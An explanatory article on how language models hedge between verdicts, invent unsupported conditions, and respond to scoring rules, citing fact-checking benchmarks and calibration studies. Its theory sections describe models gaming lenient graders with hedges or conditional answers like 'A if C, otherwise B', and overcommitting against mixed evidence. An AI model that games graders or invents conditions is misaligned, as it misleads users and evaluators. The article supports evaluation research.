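# How language models hedge between verdicts and invent conditions

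## What a conditional verdict is, and when its condition is invented

A large language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. People use these models, through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide between two options, such as which of two statements is true or which of two products is better. Instead of choosing, the model may reply that one option is right in some circumstances and the other in different ones. Sometimes the user never mentioned those circumstances and no evidence supports them. Studying this behaviour requires separating it from several other ways of not choosing, some of which are good answers.

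### Five ways to answer one question

If a model answers "Yes" to "Is a truck heavier than a boat?", it gives a directional verdict, meaning that it takes a side, as it would with "true", "false" or "A over B". A mixed verdict means that the evidence or the truth points both ways, since many trucks outweigh many boats and many boats outweigh many trucks. An insufficient verdict means that there is too little evidence to take a side. A conditional verdict means that an answer holds if and only if a named condition is met. For example, the truck is heavier if the boat is a canoe, and lighter if the boat is a car ferry. The model may also abstain, either by declining to answer or by asking for missing information, such as which truck and which boat the user means.

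A hedge is wording that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, and it can accompany any of these answers. "A truck is probably heavier" is a hedged directional verdict. It still takes a side, and it would still misinform a user who had a ferry in mind.

Mixed and insufficient verdicts both decline to take a side, but they call for different remedies. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, a study of language models as fact-checkers, points out that searching for more evidence can in principle fix an insufficiency but can't fix a failure to report a conflict, because no evidence was missing. The fact-checking dataset *AVeriTeC* (2023) also separates the two. Its annotators choose among four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Besides clashes between sources, the last label covers claims that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has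 never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed, and it can cover claims that overlook a recent change. None of the four labels is a conditional verdict, so a model that answered "true until last spring, false since" would have to label the claim as conflicting evidence.

A mixed verdict reports conflicting or qualifying evidence, while a conditional verdict also states what the answer depends on. Xu takes an example from this dataset, the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen in the body). The evidence on file refutes the claim for healthy people and adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A conditional verdict would be that the claim is false for healthy people and may be true for those patients. This sounds as cautious as a mixed verdict but asserts more, because the evidence might have been mixed for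 a different reason. In this example the condition comes from the evidence. When it doesn't, a speaker who adds one is making an extra claim and needs some ground for it.

A model can give a reason when it abstains. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline when they should. One of its questions is about "the bat's weight", and the accompanying text mentions both a wooden baseball bat and the animal. The expected response is a refusal with a code for ambiguity. From the code, users can learn what was wrong with the question, which they couldn't learn from a bare "I can't answer that".

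### A truck, a kettle and a parcel

The question about the truck and the boat is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out a fact on which its answer depends. Researchers define the term differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes underspecified requests, which pose a clear problem but omit information needed to solve it, from ambiguous requests, which leave open what problem the user means to pose. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses a broader definition that counts words with several meanings or unclear referents as one type of underspecification, alongside missing components and undetermined perspective or level of detail. The truck question is underspecified under both definitions. It also fits the label "Too vague to judge", which annotators for *NeuroComparatives* (2023), a collection of machine-generated comparisons between things,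 could choose instead of true or false when a comparison needed additional information.

A conditional verdict is a good answer here because the model hasn't invented the condition. Canoes weigh less than trucks, and car ferries weigh more.

Two statements that seem to contradict each other, "Water boils at 100°C" and "Water boils at 93°C", can both be true because air pressure falls with altitude, which lowers the boiling point. Colorado State University Extension lists boiling points of 212°F (100°C) at sea level, 203°F at 5,000 feet and 198°F at 7,500 feet. Linear interpolation between the last two values gives about 200°F, or 93°C, at 2,000 metres (about 6,560 feet). Neither statement mentions altitude, so a model that reconciles them has to bring in that condition from outside. But the condition is documented, and each statement is true at the corresponding altitude.

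The last pair is "The parcel came on Tuesday" and "The parcel came on Thursday". If both are about one parcel and one delivery, they cannot both be true. A model can still make them agree by adding a second parcel, so that one came on Tuesday and the other on Thursday, but nothing in the statements suggests a second parcel, and there is no table of parcels to check. Without other evidence, the right verdict on which statement is true is "insufficient". If the statements are themselves testimony, for instance from a driver's log and a neighbour, one could also call the evidence "mixed". It does not follow in either case that both statements are true.

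The altitude and the second parcel each remove a contradiction by adding something that isn't in the input. A definition of invented conditions therefore needs a criterion other than whether the model added material.

### Four checks on a condition

Two benchmarks define what a condition is. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 ambiguous questions and defines a condition as a set of contextual constraints that must hold for an answer to count as correct within its scope. For example, a system asked who was king of England in 1688 should answer James II for the period before the Glorious Revolution and William III for the period after it. Each condition in the dataset cites Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. *CondRelBench* (Anuyah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers relations stated in texts, such as a link between a gene and a disease. It defines a condition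 as an explicit limit on such a relation, for example to a population, a setting, a time or a dosage. The benchmark excludes conditions that are vague, restrict nothing or lack support in the text, and it labels a claim "Not Enough Evidence" if its condition has been removed or replaced.

Both definitions tie the condition to a document. Someone who asks a chatbot about boiling water usually supplies no document, so the test has to admit outside evidence too. That leaves four questions to ask about any condition in a model's answer:

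1. Is it in the input?
2. If not, does available evidence support it?
3. Does it change the verdict?
4. Does the model mark it as an assumption?

These checks are a working definition, useful for reading studies that were not designed around invented conditions. They are not an established standard.

An invented condition is one that a model presents as fact although it is neither in the input nor supported by available evidence. Asking whether a condition would change the verdict screens out conditions that don't affect it. For example, "A truck is heavier than a canoe if the canoe is green" has a condition, but the truck is heavier whatever the canoe's colour. An invented condition matters most when removing it would change the answer, as removing the second parcel does.

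| Condition | In the input? | Supported by evidence? | Changes the verdict? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boat is a canoe | No | Yes, by ordinary knowledge of weights | Yes | Sound conditional verdict |
| The water is at about 2,000 m | No | Yes, by published tables | Yes | Sound conditional verdict |
| There was a second parcel | No | No | Yes | Invented if presented as fact; a stated assumption if marked |

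How to judge the last row depends on its wording. "If there were two parcels, both statements could be true" is a stated assumption, a supposition that the model openly marks as its own, which is fine. "Both are true: one parcel came on Tuesday and another on Thursday" presents the second parcel as fact. "It depends on which parcel you mean," a phrase that models and people both use freely, falls between the two. It presupposes that there were two parcels without asserting it, and a reader may well assume so too. A study that counted only outright assertions would miss this form.

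Some existing work examines whether models state their assumptions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which plan searches, read what they find and write long reports with citations. They sorted the agents' responses to underspecified queries into three groups: Unaware (the agent shows no sign of noticing the gap and proceeds), Assume (it states an assumption and proceeds) and Ask (it abstains and asks the user). *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a test on underspecified financial questions, scores an answer's stated basis as well as its figures.

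The Unaware group points to a related failure. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* observes that a model can answer confidently by silently assigning values to variables it never asked about. A model that says "Yes, a truck is heavier" may have silently assumed a small boat. The answer then contains no invented condition to find, but its directional verdict depends on an unstated one. In a long conversation, a silent assumption from an early turn also affects every later turn and may surface only in the final answer, if at all.

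The evidence check also has a weakness, because its result depends on what evidence counts as available. There may really have been two parcels, and the model may have guessed right. The condition would still be invented by the definition above, since the model had no evidence for it, but an annotator with access to the delivery records would see a true statement. A study therefore has to define the available evidence before it starts counting invented conditions.

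### Where invented conditions fall among hallucinations

Researchers use "hallucination" to describe a model producing content that its source or the known facts do not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Work on summarisation then extended it to any passage the input document does not support, even if the passage is true.

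The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides hallucinations into two types, a division that became standard. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, as when the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. Extrinsic hallucinations add something the source neither supports nor contradicts, and they are not always false. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, keeps this division and also notes that extrinsic additions can be accurate knowledge from elsewhere.

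Under this scheme, the second parcel is extrinsic. One could argue that "the parcel" already implies a single parcel, which would make the second parcel intrinsic, and a note saying that the sender posted only one would settle the question. But the altitude is also extrinsic, so the label doesn't distinguish a useful explanation from a fabricated one.

FaithBench, a set of summaries that people checked for hallucinations, does better. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), its annotators marked a passage benign if it was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge, unwanted if it was contradictory or unsupported, and questionable if the case was unclear. The altitude would be benign and the second parcel unwanted. *HalluLens* (2025) instead redefines extrinsic hallucination as content that is inconsistent with the model's training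 data and that the input can neither support nor refute. Under that definition, the altitude is not a hallucination, because the training data surely cover it. The definition fits the parcel less well, because no training data cover this particular delivery.

An invented condition is thus best described as an unsupported extrinsic addition that changes the meaning of the rest of the summary, which most such additions do not. The invented second parcel, for example, changes "at most one of these is true" to "both are true".

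### What outputs can and cannot reveal

When a model answers "it depends", the words alone do not show why. The question may really lack a fact, the model's training text may often answer comparisons that way, or its developers may have rewarded answers that sound balanced. Saying that the model is avoiding commitment therefore assumes a motive. Xu finds that models under-use mixed verdicts even when their instructions offer them, and says that the results describe this behaviour without explaining it. Wen and colleagues classify observable behaviour in the agents' reasoning and final answers, so "Unaware" means only that an agent showed no sign of awareness. There also seems to be no published count of the conditions that models invent unprompted when they compare two things, so any estimate of how common they are has to rely on evidence about related behaviours.

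Studies of those behaviours rely on three tools. One is calibration, the match between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 70% confidence to a hundred answers, about seventy of them are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so no single case can establish it. In the face-mask example, Xu's panel of three models returned "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96, although the dataset recorded the evidence as conflicting. The deeper problem, beyond the apparent overconfidence, is that confidence in "refutes" does not address whether the claim should be judged supported or refuted at all.

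A gold label is the answer that a dataset's annotators recorded as correct. It is what allows a study to speak of overcommitment, a directional verdict where the correct label is mixed or insufficient, and of a false mixed verdict, a mixed verdict where the evidence supports one side. Gold labels embody conventions: in AVeriTeC, a claim with one refuted part and one part that lacks evidence counts as refuted, while a claim with one supported part and one that lacks evidence counts as not having enough. They also embody disagreement. A common measure of agreement is

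κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. AVeriTeC's annotators reached 0.619 over all verdicts. As Xu notes, the dataset's creators did not report agreement for each label separately, and the conflicting label, on which any study of mixed verdicts depends, could be much less reliable than the average.

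Finally, many studies use a language model as a judge, to grade or classify what other models write, because human grading is slow and expensive. Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, label each response Unaware, Assume or Ask and give a short quotation or paraphrase, or a one-sentence explanation where it found no recognition. Xu lists known biases in such judges, which favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers like their own. A vote among several judges reinforces any bias they share. A judge trained on much the same text as the model under study may also treat an invented condition, such as the second parcel, as plausible, though nobody seems to have tested this.

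## Theory: what scoring rules and training reward

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions well, often by rewarding answers that a grader scores highly. Either stage could make "it depends" more or less likely, and one can calculate part of the incentive by finding which answer has the best expected score. This shows what a scoring rule rewards, but not whether a particular model has learned to respond to it.

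### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students sitting an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Because a guess might earn a point, students never do better by leaving a blank, however little they know. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that although even a random guess has a chance on a multiple-choice test, guessing on an open question beats abstaining only if the model has some information about the answer.

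Most of the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, under which admitting ignorance may still score below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. On tests graded right or wrong, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Developers select and tune models partly by these scores, so the guessing persists. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy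 was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

The proposed remedy is to charge for errors. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the instructions state openly. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

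which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose that the model is 60% confident and the threshold is 0.75. An error costs 3 points, so the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better to abstain. With a threshold of 0.5 an error costs only 1 point, the expected score is 0.2, and the model should answer. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75. This is a slip, since the formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

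*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) turns the same rule into a training reward and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where answering would require 99% confidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering. It applies a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%, but doesn't tell the systems about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues think the question should state the penalty, because otherwise either a cautious model or a bold one could be best, depending on the unstated threshold.

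Their *Nature* paper tests this idea on four leading models of late 2025, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the question did not mention scoring, this precaution reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated the scoring, the precaution improved the score at every penalty (with no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining). Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering.

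*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes that incentives are the main cause. It argues that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, has no mechanism for detecting missing information, so incentives alone cannot make abstention perfectly reliable. Its evidence is an external checker that let no false answer through. This shows that a good checker works, but it is little evidence of what training with penalties could achieve. The incentive argument also doesn't require perfect abstention, and the models in the *Nature* test did abstain more often as the stated threshold rose. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a narrower criticism that seems right: Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes of hallucination, but their analysis of training does not separate the two empirically.

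For comparisons, the argument implies that right-or-wrong grading discourages mixed verdicts only when the test has no label for them. If the answer key for "Is a truck heavier than a boat?" contains only "yes", then "it depends" scores zero, and a directional verdict is favoured. If "mixed" is one of the available labels, a mixed verdict can be correct like any other answer. A model that puts 45% on "true", 40% on "mixed" and 15% on "false" maximises its expected score by answering "true", and would answer "mixed" if the first two figures were reversed. A model might carry the habit of avoiding mixed verdicts over to tests that have the label, though the theory doesn't establish that it will.

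The theory also largely leaves out underspecified questions. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error doesn't cover this case, because nothing in the question or the answer shows what the user meant. They also concede that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are not the only categories, and mention that a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions.

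### What pretraining contributes

Their account has two halves, grading and pretraining, and the pretraining half may explain why a model generates false statements in the first place.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting valid statements from plausible errors, provided that there are many more ways to be wrong than right and that the model's probabilities are reasonably calibrated. In the sorting task, half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors chosen at random, and a statement is classed as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model will sort badly and so will also generate falsehoods, even if its training text contained no errors. Birthdays follow no such pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the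 training text appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them so often.

Kalai and colleagues do not discuss conditions, but their argument extends to them fairly naturally. Many texts describe the effect of altitude on boiling water, as they do capital cities, but whether a particular delivery involved a second parcel is more like a person's birthday, which few texts mention. If this extension holds, models should invent conditions mainly about particulars, such as who was present or how many parcels there were, and should be more reliable about well-documented regularities.

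### When the middle answer scores best

Many studies ask for a rating on a scale and score it by its distance from the correct rating. This can reverse the incentive that right-or-wrong grading creates.

Suppose a model rates a claim on a five-point scale from 1, "certainly false", to 5, "certainly true", and its belief is split evenly between the two ends. If it answers 3, it is off by two points either way, so its squared error is always 4. If it answers 1 or 5, its squared error is 0 half the time and 16 the other half, which averages 8. Squared error therefore favours the middle label, even though that label is never exactly right. Scoring by exact matches would give 3 a score of 0 and either end an average of one half. All five labels have the same expected error of 2 if the score is the plain distance from the correct answer.

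The middle label can still have the lowest expected squared error when one answer is somewhat more probable than the other. If "certainly true" has a probability of 60%, the expected squared error is 4 for the middle label, 4.2 for the label above it and 6.4 for the top one. The label above the middle becomes the best choice only when that probability passes 62.5%. A run of middling ratings could therefore come from a model that leans one way on every item and has learned to keep its squared error low.

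Rubrics for judging answers can also reward caution. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a 1-to-5 rubric for honesty. A confident and entirely wrong answer gets 1, an unconfident and entirely wrong answer gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. Hedging a wrong answer therefore raises its score by one point. If a confident correct answer gets the full 5, a model gains from answering only when it is more than 50% confident, the same threshold as under an error penalty of 1.

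Conditional verdicts benefit most from a lenient grader. Suppose the correct answer is A and the model outputs "A if C, otherwise B". A strict grader would reject this because it doesn't commit to one answer. A lenient grader would accept it because it contains A, and would also have accepted it if the correct answer were B. With a lenient grader, the conditional verdict therefore always gets the point, while a plain guess gets it only when the guess is right. If graders are lenient only some of the time, the conditional verdict still has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a lenient grader exceeds the model's confidence in its best guess, and its advantage grows as that confidence falls.

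Some developers already guard against this kind of gaming. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each uncertain phrase beyond an allowance, so five excess hedges cut the reward to about 61% of its original value. Longer captions get a larger allowance because occasional uncertainty is natural in them. The penalty's stated purpose is to stop models from gaming the judge through systematic hedging. This suggests that the designers took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often models hedged without the penalty.

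Rewarding a model only for calibration can make it less accurate. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training a small model this way reduced its accuracy from 9% to zero. Under one such reward, its calibration error also fell from 0.51 to 0.005, because a model that is always wrong and always reports almost no confidence is well calibrated. Rewarding only correctness appears to have left the model strongly overconfident.

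### Why adding a condition makes a claim safer

A condition can also protect a claim without any help from a lenient grader, at least on one reading of the word "if". Logicians define a material conditional, "if C then A", as false only when C is true and A is false. Its probability is therefore

1 − P(C and not A).

Suppose A has a probability of 0.6, C has a probability of 0.3, and the two are independent. The conditional "if C, then A" is false only when C is true and A is false, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the conditional has a probability of 0.88. Adding an irrelevant condition has raised the chance of being right from 60% to 88%. A less likely condition raises it further. If C had a probability of 0.01, the conditional would be 99.6% likely to be true.

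The obvious objection is that people don't use "if" this way. "If the parcel came by submarine, it came on Tuesday" is true as a material conditional whenever no submarine was involved, but few people would accept it for that reason. On a more natural reading, the probability of "if C then A" is the probability of A among the cases where C holds. In the example this is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6, the same as without the condition. "If C then A" may also suggest that C has some bearing on A, in which case a speaker who adds an irrelevant condition misleads the listener. Experiments can show which reading people follow, but the incentive depends on how the grader treats a condition that turns out not to hold.

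The table applies the penalty rule with a threshold of 0.75, so an error is scored as −3. The probabilities are the same as before, and B means "not A".

| Answer | How the grader treats it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | Right if A is true | −0.6 |
| "I don't know" | Abstention | 0 |
| "A if C" | Right whenever C is false | 0.52 |
| "A if C" | No score when C is false | −0.18 |
| "A if C, otherwise B" | Right only if the half that applies is true | −1.16 |
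| "A if C, otherwise B" | Right if either half matches the key | 1 |
| "C is true, and so is A" | Right only if both are true | −2.28 |

A model that should abstain can instead answer "if C, then A", where C is irrelevant to A. If the grader counts this claim as true whenever C is false (the material reading of "if"), the model can earn a positive score. If the grader instead leaves the claim unscored when C is false, adding the condition reduces the expected loss but never makes answering better than abstaining.

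The two-sided form, the usual form of "it depends", is a riskier claim than plain A. It commits the speaker to an answer whether or not the condition holds, and when the condition is irrelevant, it is true only 46% of the time. It scores well only because a lenient grader does not check which half applies.

The last row matters most for invented conditions in the strict sense, where the model presents the condition as fact. Saying that there were two parcels adds a claim that could be false, so it makes the whole answer less likely to be true. The logic of material conditionals can explain why a model might say "if there were two parcels, both statements could be true", but not why it would say "there were two parcels". Explaining that requires a grader who fails to check the condition, or a model that cannot reliably distinguish a true condition from a plausible one.

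### Trading detail for accuracy

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, NeurIPS 2025) formalizes the idea that a weaker claim is a safer one. It proposes that an uncertain model should make its answer less specific until it can state the answer with confidence. For example, if a model is unsure whether the largest city in the United States is New York or Los Angeles, it could say "a coastal city" instead of "possibly Los Angeles".

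They treat a claim as the set of possible situations in which it is true. A less specific claim covers a larger set, and "I don't know" covers all of them. The method builds such sets in several steps:

1. Sample 100 answers to the same question from the model.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, and start from the most frequent group.
3. Add the other groups one after another, those closest in meaning first. If the most frequent answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common among the samples.
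4. For each of the growing sets, have a language model write a claim that fits the answers inside the set and excludes those outside it.
5. On questions with known answers, find how large the set must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

The last step uses a conformal method, which sets a threshold from a sample of solved cases. The method can then guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the error rate on new cases of the same kind will stay within the limit. This guarantee holds even if the model's own confidence is poorly calibrated.

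Jiang and colleagues tried this with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to write the vaguer claims. One question asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born. "Kiev" was wrong, as was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was correct. Across SimpleQA, factual accuracy rose as the answers became less specific, while the measured information each answer added to the question fell steadily. The small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, which had answered the questions as asked. Simply prompting the small model to be vaguer worked poorly and soon produced answers with little content.

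These gains depend on a grader who accepts vague answers. The researchers changed SimpleQA's grading instructions so that an answer counted if it was relevant and consistent with the correct one, because most of the vaguer claims would have been rejected under the original instructions. The change is reasonable for their purpose, and they report the loss of information alongside the gain in accuracy. A benchmark that reported only the gain in accuracy would reward vague answers, just as a lenient grader rewards "A if C, otherwise B".

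The method makes claims vaguer but never adds conditions to them. Adding a condition also makes a claim less specific, because "if C then A", read materially, is true whenever A is true and also whenever C is false. The method broadens a claim to include the alternatives that the model produced when sampled, so the user learns something about what the model is unsure of. An irrelevant condition adds every situation in which the condition fails, regardless of what the model is unsure of. For the parcel, the method might give "it came between Tuesday and Thursday", which is true on either account and needs no second parcel.

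### What raters and reward models prefer

Much post-training relies on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, and a model called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If reward models give hedged answers lower scores, this training will discourage hedging, regardless of how benchmarks score it.

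The most direct evidence comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked, on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It compared answers stated plainly with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five models scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one significantly often. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer by 22.6% on average.

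The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging and removed it from the score calculation. Afterwards, the models still scored plain answers higher on questions where they could rank the answers correctly, but began to score hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. This suggests that the models had some usable information about their own reliability, which a general bias against hedging had masked. The study covers only questions with checkable answers, and it did not test whether language models pick up the bias when trained on these rewards.

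Evidence about human raters is weaker. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty and often prefer a confident answer with a small error to an accurate one with a hedge, but it relies on studies from 2020 and 2022. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) also cites earlier work for the claim that confident-sounding answers get higher ratings whether or not they are correct. Its experiment then uses an artificial reward that gives higher scores for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". Because the experiment assumes that raters prefer confidence, it cannot confirm that they do.

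*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured whether people act on hedged statements by letting participants accept or reject what an AI system told them. When the researchers hedged all the wrong statements and no others, acceptance of wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. When the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, 69% of the hedges were on errors. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of correct statements with a needless hedge fell from 87% to 49%, though none of the differences in this part of the experiment was statistically significant. People seem to discount what an AI system hedges, which is useful if the hedges are accurate and harmful if they are not. Discounting a hedged answer is different from disliking it, since a person might rate the answer highly and still sensibly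 decline to rely on it.

None of these studies tested conditional verdicts, and their results for "I'm not entirely sure" may not apply to them. "It depends on the altitude" contains no admission of ignorance and sounds like an expert's answer, and a rater may find it more complete than either a bare answer or an admission of doubt. If so, training on preferences could discourage open admissions of doubt while having no effect on conditional answers, or even favouring them.

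### What developers ask for

Developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave, but these are poor evidence of what the models do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe it as a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems.

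The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from factual mistakes. It also says that, to avoid misunderstanding what a user wants, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. A February 2025 edition has more specific headings, which thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Two of them, "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", are guidelines, the weakest kind of rule, which a model may set aside if the context implies that the user wants something else. The heading for contested topics, "Assume an objective point of view", is a stronger rule that only an explicit instruction can override.

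The guidance to state assumptions would let a model openly suppose a second parcel but not invent one. The guidance on objectivity is harder to apply, because it may suit a question about abortion, where people disagree about values, but a model that treated a factual question with a clear answer the same way would give a false mixed verdict.

According to Kalai and colleagues in *Nature*, OpenAI loosely ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. It is unclear where a conditional answer such as "A if C, otherwise B" falls in that ranking.

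### Where the predictions conflict

These accounts predict different answers when a model is asked which of the two statements about the parcel is true. A model shaped by right-or-wrong grading would pick a day. One shaped by error penalties would say that it cannot tell, since its confidence in either day is about 50%. One that has learned to satisfy lenient graders would find a way for both statements to be true, and one that follows OpenAI's guidance would ask about the delivery or state its assumption. All of these pressures may act on the same model, and the theories don't specify how strong each one is.

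The format of the question should affect how often a model hedges. A model that must choose from a short list of labels cannot give a conditional answer, and habits learned from benchmarks should lead it to overcommit. Conditional answers should be more common in free text graded by a person or another model. The same model could therefore take sides too readily when choosing labels and hedge too much in free text. Rating scales are a partial exception, because a model trained to minimise squared error would drift towards the middle even with only five labels to choose from.

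The accounts disagree most about what happens when the stated penalty for errors rises. A model that follows the penalty rule should abstain more often, while one that uses conditions as protection should add more of them, especially unlikely ones. An experimenter could distinguish the two by announcing that an answer will count as wrong if its condition is false or unsupported. Conditions that protect the answer should then become rarer. If conditions appear just as often, the model may be repeating a form common in its training text, or it may be unable to distinguish supported conditions from unsupported ones.

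## Experiments that offer models a mixed verdict

Right-or-wrong grading need not discourage mixed verdicts if the answer key has a label for them, but a model might still avoid that label out of habit. To test this, an experimenter can give a model a claim, some evidence and a list of verdicts that includes a mixed one, then compare its choice with the answer key. The comparison can reveal both when the model picks a definite verdict though the correct one is mixed, and when it picks a mixed verdict though the correct one is definite.

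In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) reported an early sign that models rarely choose an uncommitted option. Their test set, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge, which models answer with "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". In one task, the user claims to know something false and then asks whether it is true. GPT-4o chose "undeterminable" 6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.6%. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that "undeterminable" might have been the better answer, because nobody can know something false, which makes the question contradictory. But the statements were false, so "no", which GPT-4o chose 72% of the time, also seems a good answer. GPT-4o also answered "undeterminable" when the answer was clearly "yes", as when a user said "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asked whether they believed it.

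Competitions based on AVeriTeC, the fact-checking dataset with a label for conflicting evidence, are closer to the question. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), each competing system had to retrieve its own evidence and choose one of the dataset's four labels. According to *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025), the baseline system for the 2025 competition could improve on both the mixed and the insufficient-evidence labels. But it could also improve at finding evidence, and a system that finds only one side's evidence will naturally take that side.

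### A test with the evidence supplied

Xu avoided this problem by giving models the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so the models didn't have to search for it. For each claim, a model returned one of four labels: supports, refutes, not enough information, or conflicting. Of the 285 claims in the sample, 150 had a gold label of mixed, 35 insufficient, 50 supported and 50 refuted. Xu calls a verdict of "supports" or "refutes" on a mixed claim "cherry-pick override", because the model was given evidence for both sides but its verdict reflects only one. One example is the verdict of "refutes" on the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, despite the qualification about lung patients.

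The prompt strongly encouraged mixed verdicts. It listed four situations that call for one, such as evidence that supports one part of a claim and refutes another. It told the model not to label such cases "refutes", even if the claim was mainly misleading. All three of its worked examples ended in a mixed verdict. The model had to write one to three sentences of reasoning, then its verdict, then its confidence.

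Xu first tested a panel of three older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini), which decided by majority vote. Four newer models then judged the same claims individually, with extended reasoning switched off or minimized. The results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

| Model | Overcommitment, mixed evidence (150 claims) | Overcommitment, insufficient evidence (35 claims) | False mixed verdicts (100 one-sided claims) |
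|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 9% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 29% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20% | 18% |

Each of the four newer models overcommitted on more than a fifth of the mixed claims, and the panel on slightly less than a fifth, even though the prompt included arguments against doing so. They also took sides when the evidence was insufficient. Xu concludes that models under-use both labels for not taking a side, not just the one for conflicting evidence. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that training rewards confident guesses, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The 35 insufficient claims are too few for a precise comparison. GPT-5.6 Terra is the only model whose 95% intervals for the two kinds of overcommitment don't overlap, and it took sides less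 often when the evidence was insufficient than when it was mixed.

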